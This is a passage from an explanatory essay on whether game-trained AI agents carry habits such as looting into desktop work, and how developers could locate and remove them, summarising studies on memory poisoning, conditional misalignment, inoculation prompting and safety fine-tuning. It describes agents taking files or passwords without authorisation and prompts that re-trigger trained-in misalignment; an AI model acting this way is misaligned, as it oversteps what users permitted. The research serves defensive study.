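The Game-TARS team trained its model on all the data together, after finding that training in stages made the final model worse. According to *Game-TARS*, the mixture contained about 233 billion tokens of gameplay, 200 billion of general material such as captioned images, and just over 20 billion of research, coding and desktop work. There was therefore about eleven times as much recorded play as recorded work. Adding the general material and the recorded work raised the model's success rate in Minecraft from 65% to 72%. The team did not report how training on gameplay affected the way the model handles files.

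The recorded work includes managing files, so it should help the model tell folders from the chests in games, if the recordings show only what each task required. Twenty billion tokens may be plenty for this, even if game data makes up far more of the training mixture.

But recordings of desktop work can also include exploration. For UI-TARS-2, ByteDance installed recording software on people's own computers and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Some were experts, and others were novices asked to solve unfamiliar tasks by exploring and by trial and error. A novice looking for a setting will open many irrelevant menus and folders. If UI-TARS-2 rummages through a shared folder, it may have learned this from these recordings rather than from games.

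Both agents also have memories like those in prompted frameworks. UI-TARS-2 keeps its latest steps in full and older episodes as summaries. Game-TARS drops old screenshots but keeps the thoughts it wrote at the time, which lets it look back over more than 2,000 steps. A thought such as "cabinets usually contain food" can stay in memory after the screenshot of the cabinet is gone. The team trained Game-TARS with the same memory scheme, so the model learned to act on these notes.

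The Game-TARS prompt can also contain gameplay. Some controls are hard to describe in words, so the developers include short clips that show what happens after a key press. A clip of a player opening a chest, for example, would show the model both what the key does and that players open chests.

### What developers disclose about games

Someone who builds a framework on another company's frozen model depends on that company to say whether the model's training included games or the logs of other agents.

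System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, are the natural place to check whether a model was trained on gameplay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on data and training. To answer the question, a company would have to state in such a section whether the data includes recorded play, whether the model practised in games for reward, and how much of each there was. A general reference to internet data would not provide these details.

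Some developers' statements about training rule out one source of game habits but not others. Microsoft AI (2026) states that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch on "clean, enterprise-grade data" and without distillation from other companies' models. Distillation means training a model on another model's output, so MAI-Thinking-1 should not have inherited habits from the logs of other companies' agents, such as one built on GPT-4o. But "enterprise-grade" describes the data's quality, not its subject, so the data could still include games.

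A model's maker can also publish its training tasks. *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes the release of a model together with its full reinforcement learning recipe and a large collection of training environments. A framework builder can search such a collection for games. Prime Intellect, the company behind the model, also runs a public hub to which other developers contribute. Every's *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It's Learning by Playing Games Again* reports that the hub has hundreds of environments, including Wordle and 2048. A list of titles is more useful than a statement that a model "trained on games", because some games, including these two, have nothing to loot.

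AI developers can also buy gameplay data. The games company Arkadium offers data from billions of plays, along with game environments for reinforcement learning. This shows that a market exists, but not which models were trained on the data.

If a developer doesn't disclose whether it trained a model on gameplay, testing the model in games gives only a rough indication. Unmodified Gemini models almost always failed in SIMA 2's training games, which is good evidence that Google had not trained them extensively on that kind of play. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a newer model might play well because of better vision and reasoning. Google now has both the gameplay recordings and a working method for training Gemini on them. Someone building an office agent on a future Gemini model could not tell from the agent's spreadsheets whether Google had used either.

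### The three carriers in each system

The table below lists the main systems by carrier. "Documented" means published material describes game content in that part of the agent; it doesn't mean anyone has found a habit there. "Possible" means the design allows game content there, and "ruled out" means the agent has no such part.

| System | Weights | Prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle with GPT-4o | Possible | Documented (rules for play, leftover wording) | Documented (skills, summary) |
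| Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon | Documented (knowledge of the remakes) | Documented (instructions for play) | Documented (goals, map, summary) |
| VPT | Documented | Ruled out | Ruled out, apart from recent frames |
| NitroGen | Documented | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| SIMA 2 alone | Documented | Possible | Documented (recent steps only) |
| SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro | Documented in SIMA 2, possible in Gemini Pro | Possible | Documented (running summary) |
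| UI-TARS-2 | Documented | Possible | Documented (recent steps, summaries) |
| Game-TARS | Documented | Documented (clips of play) | Documented (its own earlier thoughts) |
| Llama models trained on *Orak* logs | Documented | Documented (game prompts) | Documented (reflections, plans) |

In every system that can follow a written request to rename a report, a game habit could reside in the weights, the prompt or the memory. Only VPT and NitroGen lack one or more of these, and neither can follow such a request.

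## Finding which part holds a habit, and removing it

If an agent that has played games copies a list of passwords while renaming a report, its developer needs to know which part to change. Emptying the memory takes seconds and retraining can take days, but either is wasted if the habit came from somewhere else. The developer can find the source by giving the agent the same desktop task with different weights, memory and prompts.

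### One task under eight conditions

The experiment uses two versions of each part. The weights come from before or after gameplay training, the memory is empty or contains notes from play, and the prompt is neutral or game-like. A game-like prompt might describe the renaming as a quest, but it must not invite the agent to collect things, because an agent that did so would only be following the prompt. Testing every combination gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

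In each condition, the agent repeats the task of renaming the report many times, and the experimenter counts the runs in which it takes a file without authorisation. Inspecting the folder only at the end would miss an agent that opened the password list and closed it again. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Beyond Task Completion*, where they trained agents to operate computers safely. Their software checks for forbidden actions after every step, so a run counts as unsafe even if the agent later undoes the action.

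The table gives invented results for the four conditions with a neutral prompt.

| | Original weights | Weights after gameplay training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 2% | 15% |
| Memory from play | 40% | 60% |

On its own, memory from play raises the rate by 38 percentage points, and gameplay training raises it by 13. If these effects simply added up, the agent with both would take files in 2 + 38 + 13 = 53% of runs. It does so in 60%, which leaves 7 points over:

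$$r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{training}} + r_{\text{neither}} = 60 - 40 - 15 + 2 = 7$$

Statisticians call this an interaction. The 7 points appear only when the agent has both the trained weights and the notes. Clearing that agent's memory lowers its rate by 45 points, to 15%, and restoring its original weights instead lowers it by 20, to 40%. These reductions add up to 65 points, although the agent is only 58 points above the starting rate. The sum counts the 7 points twice because removing either part eliminates them.

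A leftover effect therefore means that no single part holds the whole habit. If the memory held all of it, the notes would raise the rate by the same amount with either set of weights, but here they add 38 points with the original weights and 45 with the trained ones. In an extreme case, the rate might be 60% for the trained model with the notes and 2% for the other three combinations. A developer who tested only the trained model without the notes and the original model with them would find nothing wrong.

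The leftover depends on the scale, however. Memory multiplies the odds of taking a file by about 33, and training multiplies them by about 9. Together, these would predict a rate of 85%, so 60% is lower than expected. Percentage points are more useful to a developer who wants to know how many jobs will go wrong, but a small leftover is little evidence of what happens inside the model. Measuring the leftover also takes many runs. With 100 runs per condition, its standard error would be about 8 points, so a result of 7 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

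The other four conditions repeat the test with a game-like prompt, because trained behaviour can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled its training data. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with that prompt. Nearly all of the effect required both the fine-tuned weights and the prompt, so testing with only a neutral prompt would have missed it.

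The test can locate a habit only in parts that the experimenter can switch on and off. If the model's maker had already trained it on games, part of the habit could be in the original weights, and therefore in the 2%.

### Deleting, filtering and warning

Deletion is the most reliable way to remove a habit from memory or a prompt. In the example, it brings an agent with the original weights from 40% back to 2%. In the refund and medical cases that Shao and colleagues wrote, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the stored records, which suggests that deletion can remove a habit completely. But it also removes anything useful in the notes, such as the strategies that helped SE-Agent fix more bugs.

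Ideally, a filter would keep the useful notes and remove the rest. Shao and colleagues measured something close to this for programs that agents fetch from the internet. They hid malicious code in eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn each one into a reusable tool. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious model, refused only 7.3% of them. When the prompt told it to judge each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2.7% to 68.5%, so almost a third of the samples still got through. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers suggest an automatic scan before storage and a check by a second model before reuse, but they have not tested this.

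Filtering out a game habit may be harder, because a note like "searching the cabinets produced food" is true and contains nothing malicious. A cruder filter could label each note with the software it came from and withhold game notes during office work. This would also withhold general lessons, such as how to handle slow menus, but no one would have to recognise a habit.

Shao and colleagues restored some of SE-Agent's refusals with a warning that notes were for reference only. They also tried the warning on the sales, service, medicine and finance cases, and checked whether it made SE-Agent worse at fixing bugs.

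| | No notes | Notes | Notes with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Malware requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe answers in sales, service, medicine and finance | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Software bugs fixed | 46% | 60% | 60% |

The warning did not reduce programming performance, but it recovered only a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. This may overstate its effect, because the researchers combined it with reminders suited to the task, such as one to keep generated code safe. A safety reminder helped even less in their experiment without memory, where a model chose between three answers, lowering the share of harmful completions from 83.1% to 77.5%.

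### Training a model to withstand bad notes

Another option is to change how strongly a model responds to its notes. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a supervisor to models that train themselves on tasks they invent, the kind of training that had made Shao and colleagues' models less safe. The supervisor is a second language model that reviews each proposed task, plan, reasoning and answer, and the result of running it. It describes problems without giving solutions, and the software condenses these comments and adds them to the prompt for the next round of training.

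The researchers then gave the models 41 cases in which misleading records of past successes favoured a bad action. The table shows the share each model handled safely.

| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed safety rules | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |

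The first two columns correspond to two of the eight conditions, which have the same bad memory but different weights. Self-training raised the 8B model's rate of unsafe answers from 39% to 66%. If neither version gave unsafe answers with an empty memory, that whole increase would be a leftover effect, but the published comparison does not include that condition.

ANCHOR more than reversed the damage in the 8B model but did not fully reverse it in the other two. Some of the improvement may come from a close match between training and test, because the supervisor's instructions list unnecessary freebies as a sign of reward hacking and the service cases test for unrequested refunds. Even so, the 8B model handled all of the finance cases safely but only 40% of the service cases, which are the closest to the container habit.

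### Fixing one route in Bleeding Edge

Changing a habit in the weights of a game-trained policy takes more work. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this at Microsoft Research in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, using the team combat game Bleeding Edge. At the start of a match, players run across a small island to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad.

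Jelley and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play from 8,788 matches. The policy saw only the screen and produced controller inputs. In 1,000 test runs, it reached a pad 56% of the time. It used all three routes but preferred the middle one, as the players did. They note that such an agent will also learn undesirable behaviour from novice or malicious players. Preferring one route is harmless, but training stores that preference in the weights the same way it would store a habit of looting.

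Next, they fine-tuned the policy on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad. It now reached a pad 89% of the time and used the three about equally. The researchers recorded 2,400 runs by this agent, and a program ranked them, with runs to the wanted pad first, runs to the other pads next and failures last. Within each group, faster runs ranked higher. They used 1,000 of the runs to train a reward model, a network that scores each run, by minimising

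$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\tau_w) - \hat r(\tau_l)\big)$$

over pairs of runs. Here $\hat r$ is the score, $\tau_w$ the better run and $\tau_l$ the worse one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. A run that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being the preferred one. When the reward model reused the agent's own network, about 100 comparisons were enough for over 90% accuracy. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many in less than an hour.

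Finally, the agent played 9,600 episodes, about a day of real-time play, while reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that scored well. This worked for the left pad, but the agent reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. Only 1% of its earlier successful runs to the right pad had started on the right-hand side, so in the half of episodes that began there, it produced little good behaviour to reward. An extra round of imitation, on the best-scoring 20% of the recorded runs, solved the problem.

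The same difficulty could arise with looting. Reinforcement learning can strengthen restraint only if the agent sometimes shows it, so an agent that opened every chest would first need examples of walking past one. It is also unclear how thoroughly reinforcement learning removed the other routes, because the researchers used it to change only the last layer of the network and evaluated the agent in the same part of the game, with the same character.

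### Steering VPT for $60

Retraining can be much cheaper when a developer starts from a capable policy and needs a simpler change. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) retrained VPT to follow short instructions, such as to chop down a tree, in *STEVE-1*. This took $60 of computing, about 1% of what had already been spent on computing for VPT. These figures exclude the earlier cost of paying people to record their play.

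The researchers took recordings of Minecraft and treated what happened at the end of each stretch as the goal of the actions before it. This let the policy learn which actions lead to which outcomes without anyone labelling the goals. A second, small network learned to translate written instructions into these goals, starting from 2,000 short clips that people had described. With a suitable instruction, the new agent collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT.

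VPT's old tendencies were still there, though. The fine-tuned policy often ignored its goal and behaved as VPT would have. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this while the agent was playing, by computing the score of each action with and without the goal:

$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f(o, g) - \lambda\, f(o)$$

In this formula, $o$ is what the agent has seen, $g$ the goal, $f$ the logarithm of an action's probability up to a constant, and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction. With a good value of $\lambda$, the agent collected 15 times as much wood as without the correction.

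Suppose the agent passes a chest on its way to a hut. It opens the chest with probability 0.7 if it has no goal and 0.4 if its goal is to reach the hut. With $\lambda = 5$, the correction lowers the probability to about 0.001. But if the probability is 0.7 with or without the goal, the corrected probability is also 0.7. The method can therefore suppress looting only if the instruction already discourages it somewhat. The tendency also remains in the weights, so it returns when the policy is run without the correction.

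### Asking for the habit during training

Developers can also try to keep a habit from spreading. In inoculation prompting, they add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model often wrote in capitals afterwards but answered new questions in English.

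They suggest that this works because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.99, the loss from the choice of language falls from 4.6 to 0.01, so that choice does little to change the weights during training.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. For models trained on insecure code, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers to other questions. An instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors did too, but a similarly worded one that left out the errors did not. In another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues report that the more strongly an instruction brings out the behaviour before training, the less of it remains afterwards. A developer can therefore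 compare candidate instructions before training the model.

For gameplay, the instruction could be that the agent may take anything in this world. The model might then learn how to open chests without becoming more inclined to open things elsewhere. This is untested and would require a policy that understands instructions, such as SIMA 2 or Game-TARS. It could not work for VPT, which receives no text.

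### When trained-away behaviour comes back

Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour. It is hard to tell whether the behaviour is gone or has only stopped appearing in the usual tests.

Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned to write insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about ten times as often as it did to ordinary questions, though in only 0.41% of cases. The later training therefore removed most of the behaviour, but slightly less than the ordinary questions suggested.

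Inoculation leaked more in some cases. The same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but they did so almost every time with it, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. By analogy, a developer who inoculated an agent against looting might trigger the habit by later adding "never open other people's folders" to its prompt. But the results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction leaked much less.

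Dubiński and colleagues also found a problem with the educational code, which had seemed harmless in the original study of emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt presented the question as preparation for a class, though GPT-4o showed hardly any effect. This makes the comparison between educational code and looting in a game less reassuring, because a model that recognised an acceptable setting during training may still give misaligned answers when a later prompt resembles that setting.

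A prompt can bring a behaviour back without looking like the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than the wording does. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used an invented word to mark the setting in which bad behaviour belonged. Without the word, the model's misalignment score was 0.21. A prompt that mentioned a simulation raised it to 0.43, and one that mentioned quarantine raised it to 0.51. If a game habit behaved like this, telling an office agent that it was in a simulation might bring the habit back.

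Whose answers the model trains on also seems to matter. When given the exact inoculation instruction after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on other people's actions, so an inoculation instruction may trigger more unwanted behaviour after behavioural cloning than after reinforcement learning.

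### Teaching restraint together with skill

Kang and colleagues taught an agent restraint while teaching it to use a computer. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent finished a task despite a hazard such as a fake website, and 81 in which it refused. The table shows the share of tasks completed on OSWorld and the share of attacks avoided on OS-BLIND, a test in which harmless instructions can lead to harm because of the situation on the computer.

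| Training | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Refusals made up only 3% of the recordings but accounted for most of the gain in safety. Later reinforcement learning reduced that gain by only 2 points, whereas VPT had lost skills during reinforcement learning without a penalty. Shao and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of examples to repair a self-trained model and raised its share of safe answers by only about 3 points. The models and tests differ too much to show that teaching safety early works better than adding it later, but the difference in results is a reason to try teaching it early.

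The researchers acknowledge that the attack-avoidance score is limited because it counts every run without harm, including those in which the agent got stuck. When they replaced the hazard recordings with more refusals, the agent avoided about as many attacks but completed only 43.2% of the ordinary tasks, so refusing more often is a poor substitute for learning to finish a job safely.

One of their hazards resembles the list of passwords. The agent receives login details that have nothing to do with its task, and a run counts as safe only if it does not enter them on an unrelated login page. Developers of game-trained agents could record similar runs, in which the agent renames a report, leaves the neighbouring folders alone and stops. Kang and colleagues did not train their agent on gameplay, so it is unknown whether a few dozen such recordings could outweigh thousands of hours of looting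 in games.

### Memory that nobody reads

A habit stored in an agent's memory or prompts is easy to remove, but it may last as long as one in the weights if nobody inspects the text. Developers have no obvious reason to examine notes that make an agent better at its job, as SE-Agent's did. Cradle's published prompts for a video editor still mentioned Red Dead Redemption 2, although anyone could have deleted the sentence.

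People can read an agent's memory, unlike its weights. Reading it helps most when a habit is written as an explicit instruction, such as "search every room before leaving", and less when the text looks harmless, as SE-Agent's strategies for fixing bugs did.

Developers can remove notes without understanding them by starting each job with an empty memory. They can also run the same task with and without the notes and compare the results. For weights, the equivalent is to go back to a copy from before gameplay training, but a company that received only the finished model does not have that copy.

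The objection is therefore strongest against agents that keep one memory across all their work, because their notes from games stay in use until somebody clears them.
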